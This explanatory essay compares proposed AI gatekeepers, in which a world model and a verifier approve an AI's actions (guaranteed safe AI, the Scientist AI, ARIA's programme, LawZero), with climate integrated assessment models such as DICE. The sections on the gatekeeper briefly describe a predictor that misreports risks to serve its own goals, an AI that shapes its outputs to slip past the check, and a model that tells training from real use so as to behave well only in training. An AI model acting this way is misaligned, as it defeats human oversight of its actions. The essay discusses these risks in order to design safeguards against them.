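# Whole-World Consequence Models for Approving AI, and the Lessons of Climate Integrated Assessment

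## What is a whole-world consequence model, and what would it approve?

A consequence model predicts what an action or policy will do to the world. Engineers use such models to test a bridge design before construction, and finance ministries use them to estimate the effects of a tax. A whole-world consequence model covers both physical and social effects. Some AI safety researchers want to use one to decide what powerful AI systems may do. The AI would propose an action, the model would predict the results, and the action would go ahead only if the predicted harm stayed within a limit.

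Climate economics offers the closest thing to a trial of this idea, and it is worth studying because AI approval has no comparable record yet. Climate researchers have been building models of this sort since the early 1990s. These integrated assessment models (IAMs) link the economy, the climate and the harm from warming in one calculation. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, Pindyck (2015) reports that a US government working group used three of them to put a price on carbon emissions, and argues that IAMs are unfit to guide policy at all.

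### From brakes to power markets

In AI research, "world model" usually means something narrower. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes physical world models as learned simulators in which a robot can rehearse its movements before making them. Worden, in *AI and World Models* (2026), considers this too narrow for a model used to veto AI, because the unforeseen effects of an AI's actions are as much social as physical.

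A model of a car's emergency brake predicts whether the car will stop in time, given its speed, the distance to the obstacle, the grip of the tyres and the delay before the pads bite. The event lasts a few seconds, and engineers know the equations and can repeat the test on a track as often as they like. Even so, factors outside the model can affect safety somewhat. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars once they get used to them, and that an earlier safety record might then no longer hold.

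Suppose an AI system proposes a new rule for a national power market that pays generators less for keeping spare capacity ready. Supply and demand have to balance every second, so the model must include the physics of the grid. Traders will change their bids within days, and households will see the effect on their bills months later. Investors will build or close power stations over the next decade, and a government that dislikes the bills may scrap the rule halfway through. These effects interact. A plant closed in year six, for example, can't help balance the grid on a cold evening in year seven. A whole-world model has to combine physical and social effects, carry results from one scale to another, and simulate years of change. The country has only one power market, so nobody can test the rule there repeatedly before adopting it.

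Dalrymple and colleagues introduced the name guaranteed safe AI (GS AI) for designs that combine a world model, a verifier and a safety specification, which states precisely which outcomes are acceptable. On their account, the model needs only as much detail as the specification and the setting demand, so even a whole-world model need not copy everything. A model of flight is enough to keep a drone inside a fence. Guaranteeing that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would take a very detailed model, because "harm" is a broad term and whether advice causes it depends on many kinds of facts about the world. Engineers have built adequate models by hand for aircraft and car controllers. For systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems, Dalrymple and colleagues think hand-building may be impossible, and machines would have to learn or write the model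 instead.

Both ends of this range appear in *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a programme at ARIA, a British government research funder. Its list of possible applications runs from control units in cars to transmission planning for electricity grids, and the plan also mentions macroeconomic modelling. For scientific models in which the causes are uncertain, Ammann acknowledges that the aim of verification may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". A consistent model does not contradict itself, but it can still be wrong about the world, so consistency alone is a weak basis for approving an action.

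Worden gives reasons why the social half lags. A physical theory usually works within a known range, as Newton's mechanics does at speeds far below that of light. It explains a great deal of data with a few assumptions, and its users can often calculate how uncertain a forecast is. Theories in history, psychology and economics mostly have unclear limits, and many imply that human behaviour is unpredictable.

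Safety guarantees based on an imperfect model also weaken over long horizons. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a plan proved safe inside a model that has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step. Over n steps, the plan stays safe in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability is 99% after ten steps and about 37% after a thousand.

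### Two chains of cause and effect

An IAM estimates how much warming emissions will cause, how much damage that warming will do, and how much the damage will reduce welfare. The damage function is the equation that converts a rise in temperature into lost output or welfare. A discount rate then shrinks future losses, more for each year they lie ahead, so that economists can compare them with present ones. Regulators mostly want one figure from an IAM, the social cost of carbon (SCC), which is the present value, in money, of the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide.

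The matching chain for AI starts with an output, such as a piece of code, a trading order or a paragraph of advice. The AI itself or a person then acts on the output. The action affects people and institutions, and some of those effects count as harm.

Both chains begin with something measurable and end in a judgement about what matters, and the later steps are less well understood. Pindyck grants that physical science gives some basis for estimating how much emissions will warm the planet, but thinks economists know virtually nothing about the damage that follows. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whoever emits it, but AI outputs vary endlessly, and a capable AI might choose its outputs with the check in mind.

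### Checking an action and releasing a model

"AI gatekeeping" can refer to two decisions. The one that matters most here is whether to allow an action that an AI proposes. A gatekeeper in this sense is a system that checks proposed actions and lets through only those it can show to be acceptably safe. The other decision is release approval, in which a developer or government decides whether an AI model may be deployed at all.

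*OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, includes a simple kind of gatekeeper. This guardrail receives the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and the agent's next proposed action, then labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. If it blocks the action, the agent gets a short explanation and has to propose another. The guardrail does not give a probability of harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes something closer to a consequence model, a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that estimates the probability that another system's action will lead to harm and blocks the action if the estimate crosses a threshold.

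ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) went further, calling for a gatekeeper that would "fully understand the real-world interactions and consequences" of what it checks, although ARIA (2024) also described it as working within a given application, such as balancing an electricity grid or optimising clinical trials. The programme has since changed course. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI was advancing so fast that specialised systems no longer seemed worth funding, and that the money would do more good if spent on general verification tools. By May 2026, Ammann judged that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely.

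Release approval, by contrast, is already happening. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Meeting the threshold triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards. The threshold is based on what the model can do and involves no forecast of how many attacks will follow or what they will cost. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before training runs continue, but treated full "safety cases" as an aspiration that is harder to meet for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

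Governments are moving the same way. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in the US Congress, none of them law. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous, which can be judged only by predicting consequences. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI…* (Conner, 2026) argues that the United States already has licensing in practice. The rules behind it are hard to examine. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News) reported in September that the administration had finalised its voluntary testing framework in August without publishing it.

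The two decisions require different things of a model. A gatekeeper has the proposed action and a good deal of information about the situation, but it has to answer quickly and perhaps thousands of times a day. Whoever approves a release has weeks to think but doesn't know who will use the system or what they will use it for.

### Ranking, estimating and bounding

A consequence model can supply answers of different strength, and much confusion about what such models are good for comes from mixing them up.

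| Answer | Example | Errors it can survive | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Plan A risks fewer blackouts than plan B | Those that affect every option alike | All the options are dangerous |
| Best estimate | Plan A has about a 2% chance of causing a blackout | Those that cancel out over many decisions | One bad outcome is too large to average away |
| Bound | Plan A has at most a 2% chance of causing a blackout | Any that overstate the harm | The model leaves out a way for harm to happen |

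A ranking is the easiest to get right but the least useful for approving plans, since the top-ranked plan may only be the least dangerous of several dangerous ones. It can support approval only if one of the options is a fallback that people already accept, such as doing nothing. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, build that comparison into their version of the Scientist AI. Their guardrail withholds an answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm, compared with abstaining, by more than a set threshold. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If an answer raises the chance of some harm from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, the odds roughly double and the log-odds rise by about 0.7. An increase from one in a million to two in a million also raises the log-odds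 by about 0.7, because the test measures the proportional increase in the odds, however small the absolute increase in risk.

Small risks also add up. If a gatekeeper approves 10,000 actions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, serious harm will occur about once every hundred days on average. Bengio and colleagues therefore have good reason to set a separate limit on the chance of a harmful event across the whole deployment.

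Best estimates work well for decisions that recur often and carry modest stakes. They work badly when the probability distribution has a fat tail, meaning that probability falls so slowly as outcomes get more extreme that the extremes can dominate the average. The estimate then depends on events for which there is hardly any data.

For a catastrophic risk, the natural requirement is an upper limit on the probability of harm. Ammann suggests specifying safety this way, with the limit set relative to doing nothing. To get such a limit, the modeller needs a sound over-approximation, which is a model that includes every outcome that can happen and may include some that can't. Dalrymple and colleagues accept several grades of guarantee, from a formal proof, through a reliable upper bound on the probability of harm, down to an estimate of such a bound that converges as computing power grows. An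 estimate of this last kind can still be too low when someone relies on it, even if it would be correct with unlimited computing power.

A regulator deciding on a release might find a ranking somewhat useful for judging whether a new model is more dangerous than those already on sale. But the first model to cross a threshold, as Astra was at OpenAI, has no comparable model to be ranked against.

### How an approval goes wrong

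A false approval lets through an action that does serious harm, such as a market rule that causes blackouts. A false refusal blocks an action that would have been safe, perhaps a rule that would have prevented them. An inaccurate forecast can cause either error, but *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of the risks in learned models, identifies a mechanism that makes false approval more likely. When an AI searches for the plan with the best predicted result, it tends to favour plans whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Among ten thousand candidates, the top plan may rank first because the model overestimated its outcome more than any other's.

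The mistakes come from different kinds of ignorance. Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the right numbers in an equation, such as how far demand falls when the price of electricity rises by 10%. Structural uncertainty means not knowing the right equation, or which causes belong in the model. For example, the modeller may never have considered that traders could game the new rule. Pindyck stresses structural uncertainty in climate economics, where nobody can show whether damage grows with the square or the cube of the temperature rise. Trying thousands of values for the coefficients doesn't show which equation is right.

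Uncertainty is probabilistic when good evidence supports a probability, as with the failure rate of a brake sensor that its maker has tested a million times. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, allows no well-founded probability, as with whether a future government will nationalise the grid. Dalrymple and colleagues would handle unpredictable people by listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring a plan to be safe under every one. A wider set makes more plans fail, and Worden expects a similar effect from probabilities that reflect the real uncertainty, because broad forecasts of social outcomes would lead a careful gatekeeper to block more actions. Neither method helps with a hazard that is missing from the model. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not establish whether the available data are enough for their system to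 recognise the relevant dangers.

### The case for an explicit model, and the case against

The best argument for building a consequence model starts from the fact that officials and companies will approve or refuse AI systems with or without one. An expert who judges a system safe already has some picture of cause and effect in mind, and the argument holds that it is better to write that picture down. Pindyck sets out this view in order to oppose it. Dalrymple and colleagues defend world models for AI in the same way, arguing that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world that may be false and that a model makes those beliefs explicit. Critics can then find the faulty equation, change it and see what happens to the answer, which they can't do with a hunch.

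Pindyck replies that putting guesses inside a large model gives them a "veneer of scientific legitimacy". His example is the "Limits to Growth" controversy of the 1970s, when computer models appeared to show that the exhaustion of natural resources would bring economic decline. He says the models were a short chain of reasoning with growth rates attached, and that they left out how rising prices lead people to use less of a resource and find substitutes. In his view, people trusted the models partly because solving them took a computer.

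This history supports both sides. By 1973, economists including William Nordhaus were criticizing those models in detail because they could read the equations, as defenders of explicit models promise. The argument still gained ground with the public. Pindyck's own alternative is also a model, as he concedes. He would have experts put probabilities on a few catastrophic outcomes and combine them in a calculation that anyone can follow. The remaining dispute is whether a model large enough to trace an AI's output all the way to harm can stay simple enough for outsiders to correct it before an approval depends on it.

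## How would an AI gatekeeper built on a world model work?

In the GS AI design, nothing an AI produces takes effect until a verifier has approved it. Dalrymple and colleagues contrast this with older proposals for "boxing" a dangerous AI, which mostly restricted the channels through which it could affect the world. Under GS AI, the system may propose anything, and the verifier checks the content of the proposal. This doesn't require anyone to understand how the AI works inside. The power-market rule, which would pay generators less for keeping spare capacity ready, can serve as an example of such a proposal.

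### From proposal to approval

The world model has to predict what would happen if the rule came into force. Mathematically, it is a function that takes the present state of the market and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. Where engineers have good data, as they might for transformer failures, the set can contain a single distribution. For the chance that a future government scraps the rule, the set might contain every probability from 5% to 60%, because nobody can defend a narrower range.

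For this rule, the safety specification might require that the chance of a blackout hitting more than a million homes within five years stay below one in a thousand. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that an AI can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep seeking a higher score once it has met them.

Broader specifications need a definition of harm. The paper suggests counting an action as harmful if it leads to an outcome worse than some default level and a different action would have led to a better one. Suppose the default for a household is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the old rule would have left the household at 0.8 and a new rule leaves it at 0.65, the new rule does no harm by this definition, because 0.65 is still above the default. Whoever sets the default therefore partly decides which actions count as harmful. The paper calls applying the definition in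 a complex world model "to put it mildly, a challenge".

The verifier then uses the model to check whether the proposal meets the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10. The lower levels are forms of testing, ranging up to automated searches for inputs that make the system fail. At level 8, the verifier can measure, after a finite run, how much of the space of possibilities it has not covered. Level 9 provides an upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. Only levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees.

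Finding such a proof can take enormous effort, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one. An untrusted AI could therefore search for the proof while a small, trusted program checks it. The proof still holds only within the model, so if traders in the model never collude, the proof doesn't cover markets where they do.

After approval, while the rule is in force, a monitor compares events with the model's predictions. If generators close faster than the model allowed for, the gatekeeper suspends the AI and a backup takes over. The gatekeeper needs a backup because some systems can't simply be switched off. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car in motion. A power market can't be switched off either, and its backup might be the old payment rule.

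They also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. A six-month approval needs a forecast of what the system does in those six months, which is far easier to check than a ten-year forecast. But some effects outlast the approval. If owners dismantle two power stations in month four, restoring the old payments in month six won't bring them back. Monitoring helps most when harm builds up slowly and people can still reverse it once they notice.

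### The demand to model every relevant effect

Dalrymple and colleagues reserve the name "Guaranteed Safe AI" for systems whose quantitative safety guarantee meets three criteria, which they list in their Definition 3.1:

1. The specification expresses society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation.
2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification, relative to the world model.
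3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, if feasible, errs on the side of allowing for too much.

Outsiders could check the first two criteria by reading the specification, asking who agreed to it, and rerunning the proof. The third is much harder to check because it concerns whether the model matches the world outside it. The word "relevant" narrows the task, since a specification about blackouts need not cover house prices, but deciding what is relevant requires knowledge of causes. Lower payments might lead owners to skimp on maintenance at gas plants, which might matter on one cold night in five years. If the modeller never thinks of this effect, it will be missing from the model, and the verifier can still produce a proof that looks as good as one based on a complete model.

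Some kinds of model can meet the criterion better than others. Dalrymple and colleagues sort world models into six levels, according to how much safety each would provide if it worked. The right-hand column applies their scheme to the power market.

| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data | An AI trained on past market decisions |
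| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that predicts outages without showing why |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, which people can test by checking whether it gives enough credence to human-made ones | Machine-written models of bidding, compared with those of economists |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | A market model in which specialists have checked every equation |
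| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | The flow of power through transmission lines |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | Payment software that never pays an invoice twice, whatever its inputs |

Levels 0 and 5 both use no model, level 0 because nobody has stated the assumptions and level 5 because the guarantee doesn't need any assumptions.

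Dalrymple and colleagues expect a single system to mix levels. They suggest that level 5 might suit a system's sensors, but say that such rigour is out of reach for social phenomena, mainly because people are very complex. A highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself amount to a general AI, and they doubt that anyone could also make it understandable. Modellers may have to give up some accuracy to keep the model readable, or use sets of possible behaviours instead. The laws of physics are not enough even in the natural sciences, since whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from those laws.

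In the power market, the risk of a blackout depends on both the grid and the traders, and errors in the predicted bids carry over into the calculation for the grid. A level 4 model of the transmission lines therefore can't make up for a level 2 model of the bidding. The exception would be a grid that engineers can show will cope with any bids, but critics dispute how often a system designed that cautiously would still be useful.

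Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans, as in the most worrying scenarios, then accurate world models must be possible. This is a fair point about prediction in general, but it doesn't show that a gatekeeper could work. The AI's knowledge might exist only in a form that nobody can audit. A gatekeeper also has to cover every route to harm, whereas an AI bent on harm needs to find only one. And the argument doesn't apply to accidents, in which an AI does damage because it predicted badly.

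### The larger plan behind GS AI

The idea of modelling enough of the world to control powerful AI is older than the GS AI paper. David Dalrymple, its first author, proposed the Open Agency Architecture in 2022, and the plan developed further in 2023. The name echoes the work of Eric Drexler, whom Dalrymple and colleagues credit with an earlier account of safe AI systems as interacting parts with separate jobs.

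The plan depended on what Dalrymple called the "scientific sufficiency" hypothesis, that people could train a purely predictive model that captures the world's critical dynamics fully and accurately enough to get humanity through the most dangerous period of AI development. Human experts would also have to understand the model as well as they understand existing science. A drone fence or a car controller requires far less. The plan assumes that the important parts of the social world are both predictable enough to model and simple enough to explain.

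The model would simulate the world at many scales, so that results about physical systems could feed into calculations about whole societies. To handle Knightian uncertainty, the plan used sets of models, much as the GS AI definition later did. An action passes only if it is acceptable under every model in the set, so nobody has to invent a probability for each model.

Despite this ambition, the planned first version was a panel of experts writing down their forecasts, which is close to what Pindyck proposed for climate policy. A panel could start work without any simulation, and outsiders could read its reasoning. But it couldn't review thousands of actions a day, and its forecasts would be only as good as the experts' understanding of how societies react to new technology.

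### Averaging over theories

Yoshua Bengio, who also worked on the GS AI paper, treats rival theories differently in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which describes a Scientist AI with two parts. One generates causal theories that could explain the data, and the other uses them to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. A theory gets more weight if it explains the data well and less if it is long. Each extra bit of description halves a theory's starting weight, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. The system then averages the theories' predictions according to their weights.

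Suppose there are three theories about how traders would respond to the new market rule:

| Theory | Weight | Chance of a major blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Traders adjust their bids slightly | 70% | 0.1% |
| Some traders hold back capacity | 25% | 1% |
| Traders coordinate to hold back capacity | 5% | 40% |

The weighted average is about 2.3%, so a gatekeeper that blocks anything above 1% would block the rule. A system that relied on the best-supported theory alone would report 0.1% and let the rule through. The paper claims this as the main safety advantage of averaging, because ordinary training often leaves a neural network confident in one of several explanations that fit the data equally well. Averaging over theories also deals with some structural uncertainty.

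However, the result depends heavily on the least likely theory. If its weight drops from 5% to 1% and the difference goes to the first theory, the average falls to about 0.7% and the rule passes. Data from other markets might help set that weight, but no data exist on this rule in this market. The Open Agency Architecture's approach would avoid the weights and judge the rule by the 40% figure. This is safer here but would also block many harmless rules for which someone can think of one alarming theory.

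*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also suggests blocking an action if harm is plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. This makes the guardrail stricter when the instructions are ambiguous. The guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, or that AI might find a way around it. In practice, nobody can list every theory and average their predictions, so a neural network has to approximate the result. When the paper appeared in February 2025, researchers had tried the relevant methods only on short theories in particular fields. The paper's short-term plan was to adapt existing language models as guardrails while work on the full design continued.

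### What LawZero has proved so far

Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to build the Scientist AI. In LawZero's 2026 theory paper, Bengio and colleagues address the worry that any AI gatekeeper's predictor might develop its own goals and misreport risks to further them.

The design has two main defences against this. The first converts the training text so that it separates "someone claimed X" from "X is true". If a trader writes that the new rule is harmless, the system has to explain why the trader wrote it, and the truth of the claim is only one possible reason. The second is a training process that never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its predictions. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. It rules out, for example, rewarding a forecast because users liked it.

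Under stated assumptions, the paper proves that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that gets serious harm past the guardrail in this way. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm across many separate questions in a coordinated pattern. The proof assumes that these patterns are rare among all possible predictors, which the paper argues for at length, and that nothing in training favours them. The paper also sets requirements for converting the text but doesn't supply a finished method.

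The proof concerns honesty, but a gatekeeper must also be accurate. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, as well as deliberate misuse and inputs designed to trick the system. They judge safety by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the available evidence, which can differ from what actually happens. If the training data contain no sign that traders would game a rule like this one, a perfectly honest predictor could report a low risk of blackouts and approve the rule. The third GS AI criterion has the same gap, and better training against deception doesn't close it.

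LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. Later in July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core parts of the system at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic article from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for systems such as Claude and Gemini.

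LawZero's listed research includes an experiment relevant to how far such tests can be trusted. Its researchers disturbed the internal activity of ordinary language models during one particular sentence, then asked the models which sentence had been affected. The models could often answer with perfect accuracy. Some of these disturbances resemble a technique that developers use during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use them to tell training from real use. A predictor that could do so might behave well only during training. None of this work measures how many harmful actions a Scientist AI would stop, or how many safe ones it would block.

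*AI Safety* (2026) places the predictor inside a larger system of checks. Before an AI agent could install a software patch, the predictor would estimate the benefits, harms and uncertainty, and partly independent controls would provide further checks. This is a sensible way to limit the damage from an unintentional mistake. It works better for a patch than for a market rule, because engineers can test a patch on a copy of the system and remove it if it fails.

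### What happened to ARIA's gatekeeper

The largest practical attempt to build such a gatekeeper began in Britain in 2024, when ARIA launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple. As Ammann recounts, the plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Success was supposed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

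In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA abandoned its search for a team to develop the specialised AI for this workflow. Dalrymple told ARIA that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants because AI was advancing so fast. The programme moved £18 million from this work into its tools for mathematical modelling and verification.

Ammann's May 2026 plan adds a political reason, which is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers is becoming less likely. The plan shifts the programme's focus to making society more resilient.

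The pivot doesn't show that whole-world models fail, because neither reason for it concerned whether they work. The speed of AI progress affected who should build the AI that uses the tools, and the political outlook affected whether governments would require a gatekeeper even if one worked. ARIA said in November 2025 that its conviction in the programme's vision had not changed, but a funder's conviction isn't evidence that the models work, and the new plan postpones the hardest test.

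The programme now starts with cybersecurity. Ammann points to an urgent need, as AI makes attacks easier, and to an encouraging precedent. In HACMS, an American military research programme, software with formal proofs of correctness withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard. The work of proving grew too fast as systems got larger, but AI might now do much of it. Dalrymple also mentioned that results come back faster in information technology. Another advantage, which neither gives as a reason for the change, is that programmers can state exactly what software should do, and proving that it does so usually takes few assumptions about society.

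Parts of the gatekeeper remain on a smaller scale. Ammann still wants automated controllers with a monitor and a certified backup, and she wants the people affected to help decide which risks are acceptable. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

The programme's approach to climate shows how its ambition has narrowed. In a 2024 paper, Dalrymple and colleagues listed a "climate agent" among the possible uses of GS AI. The agent would devise geoengineering schemes and use a climate model to verify that they would stabilise the climate without harming ecosystems. Ammann, who contributed to the paper, now treats climate modelling as an area for the programme to take up later. The goal would be to make climate models easier to audit and more useful for important decisions, but not to certify an AI to act on them by itself.

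## How does a climate model turn a tonne of carbon into a sum of money?

The best known IAM is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy. William Nordhaus, the early critic of the "Limits to Growth" models, developed it around 1990. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the latest version, DICE-2023. The model treats the world as a single region that makes a single good, and it moves forward in five-year steps. The working paper of the same title (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023) reports that a standard run of eleven scenarios over 500 years takes 12 seconds on a fast PC.

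### DICE, equation by equation

The model starts with what the world economy produces:

Y = A K⁰·³ L⁰·⁷

Y is output before any climate losses, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is population (which doubles as the workforce), and A is productivity. The modeller supplies the paths of population and productivity in advance. Producing all this releases carbon dioxide:

E = (1 − μ)(σY + E_land)

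E is emissions, E_land is emissions from land use, and σ is the carbon dioxide released per dollar of output without climate policy. At first σ falls by 1.5% a year. μ is the share of emissions that policy prevents, now about 5%.

The carbon then enters four reservoirs, numbered i = 1 to 4, which drain at different speeds:

change in Rᵢ = ξᵢE − Rᵢ/(ατᵢ)

M = M₀ + R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + R₄

Rᵢ is the carbon in a reservoir, ξᵢ the share of emissions that goes into it, and τᵢ a number of years that sets how slowly it drains. M is the carbon in the air and M₀ its level in 1765. The reservoirs imitate, with little computation, how carbon leaves the air in much larger models, and have no physical meaning. The factor α rises as the land and oceans fill with carbon, which slows the draining. Earlier versions of DICE lacked this factor, which matters a great deal for large emissions. After a century in the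 big carbon-cycle models, 30% of a pulse of 100 billion tonnes of carbon is still in the air, compared with 70% of a pulse of 5,000 billion tonnes. DICE-2023 tracks small pulses closely but still does badly on the 5,000-billion-tonne one.

More carbon in the air traps more heat:

F = 3.93 log₂(M/M₀) + F_other

F is the extra heating in watts per square metre, and F_other is the part that comes from other gases and causes. The logarithm means that every doubling of carbon adds the same 3.93 watts. Warming since 1765, T, is the sum of a fast part and a slow part, and each moves towards its final level in the same way:

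next Tⱼ = Tⱼ + sⱼ(qⱼF − Tⱼ)

Here j stands for fast or slow, qⱼ is the eventual warming per watt, and sⱼ is the share of the remaining gap that closes in one five-year step. That share is about 71% for the fast part and 2% for the slow part. If carbon in the air doubled and stayed at that level, the fast part would add about 1.7 °C and the slow part would add another 1.3 °C over centuries.

The damage function converts this warming into a loss:

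Ω = 0.003467 T²

Ω is the share of output lost, which comes to 3.1% at 3 °C and 7.0% at 4.5 °C. The coefficient combines published studies with the modellers' own judgement, and Barrage and Nordhaus warn against using the equation much above 4 °C. Preventing emissions costs money too:

Λ = θμ²·⁶

Λ is the share of output spent on abatement, and θ is the share it would take to prevent all emissions. That second share falls from 11% in 2020 to 2.7% by 2100. Because of the exponent, preventing half of all emissions costs about a sixth as much as preventing all of them.

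After both losses, the world has Q = (1 − Λ)(1 − Ω)Y left to consume or invest. Damage in one decade therefore leaves less to invest and shrinks the economy of the next. Finally, DICE adds up the well-being of everyone over the whole run:

W = sum over all periods of Π L c¹⁻ᵠ/(1 − φ)

W is total welfare, c is consumption per person, and Π is the discount factor, which gives later periods less weight. φ controls how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. At the working paper's value of 1.5, an extra dollar is worth an eighth as much to someone four times as rich.

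A solver searches for the path of emission cuts and saving that makes W as large as possible. In DICE-2023 that path leads to 2.6 °C of warming in 2100, compared with 3.6 °C under current policies. The path doesn't hold warming to 2 °C, because the damage function doesn't change abruptly there.

### Adding one tonne

To put a price on a tonne, the modeller runs the model twice, first as a baseline and then with a pulse of extra emissions in one year and everything else unchanged. The modeller subtracts the damage in the first run from the damage in the second, year by year, discounts the differences to the present, adds them up and divides the total by the size of the pulse. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets out this procedure in its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023). The pulse is usually larger than a tonne. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022) used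 100,000 tonnes of carbon in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*.

To illustrate the arithmetic with invented round numbers, suppose that a pulse of one billion tonnes of carbon dioxide makes the world 0.001 °C warmer at every later date, that T °C of warming causes damage equal to 0.003 T² of output, and that the discount rate is 2% a year.

| Years from now | World output | Warming, without and with the pulse | Damage without the pulse | Damage with the pulse | Extra damage per tonne | Present value |
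|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $100 trillion | 1.000 and 1.001 °C | $300.0 billion | $300.6 billion | $0.60 | $0.40 |
| 60 | $200 trillion | 2.000 and 2.001 °C | $2,400.0 billion | $2,402.4 billion | $2.40 | $0.73 |
| 100 | $400 trillion | 3.000 and 3.001 °C | $10,800.0 billion | $10,807.2 billion | $7.20 | $0.99 |

Each row gives the harm in a single year. If each year represents the forty years around it, the SCC is about $85. The extra warming stays the same, but the yearly harm grows twelvefold because the economy is four times larger by the end and an extra thousandth of a degree does three times as much harm at 3 °C as at 1 °C. At a discount rate of 4%, the SCC would be about $26.

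DICE calculates the SCC by a shortcut. Its solver already works out how much one more tonne would lower W and how much one more dollar of consumption would raise it, and the SCC is the first number divided by the second. Any SCC depends on the future assumed. For a tonne emitted in 2020, Barrage and Nordhaus get $66 under current policies but $50 on the path that maximises welfare, where the tonne does less harm because the world it warms is cooler.

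A gatekeeper that compares an action with doing nothing would also need two runs. Subtracting one run from the other removes some errors. If the toy model overstated damage by $50 billion a year in both runs, the SCC would still be $85. But if the true damage coefficient were 0.006, the SCC would double, and the subtraction would not reveal the mistake. Emitting a tonne of carbon is also unusually easy to assess, because it is too small an action to change the course of the world economy. The power-market rule could lead to an entirely different pattern of investment, and there would be no price per unit to reuse for the next rule.

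### Models that weigh harm and models that take a target

US agencies relied on DICE together with two similar models, FUND and PAGE, for over a decade. Mastrandrea compared versions from the 2000s in *Calculating the Benefits of Climate Policy*. DICE had one damage function for the whole world. FUND had separate ones for farming, forests, water, energy, health, storms and other sectors in each region, and it made some of them less vulnerable as countries grew richer. PAGE included the chance of an abrupt climate shock, and its users always ran it many times with randomly drawn values for the uncertain numbers. The models also differed in their physics. FUND warmed more slowly than large climate models did, so its damage came later and was discounted more.

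All three are cost-benefit IAMs, because they weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the harm from warming. Weyant (2017) contrasts such highly aggregated models with "detailed process" models in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change*. Detailed process models describe options for cutting emissions, and often the effects of warming, without necessarily adding up all the harm in a single measure. A typical one represents the power stations, fuels, crops and land use in each region. Its users often take a temperature limit as given and look for the cheapest way to stay below it. This work needs no damage function, because governments have already chosen the limit, so the long dispute over what a degree of warming costs mostly doesn't affect it.

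According to NBER's *Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change*, small models can fully compare costs and benefits but are weak on regional and industrial detail, while large models provide that detail but are less transparent and can't fully analyse uncertainty.

The two kinds of model overlap. The modified DICE in *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* finds the cheapest route to a fixed temperature target, as a process model would. DICE-2023 also uses a key number from process models, a median price of $515 a tonne for removing the last emissions in 2050. But only a cost-benefit model estimates how much harm an action does, as an AI gatekeeper would have to, so the disputes over DICE and similar models matter more here.

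### What the newer models changed

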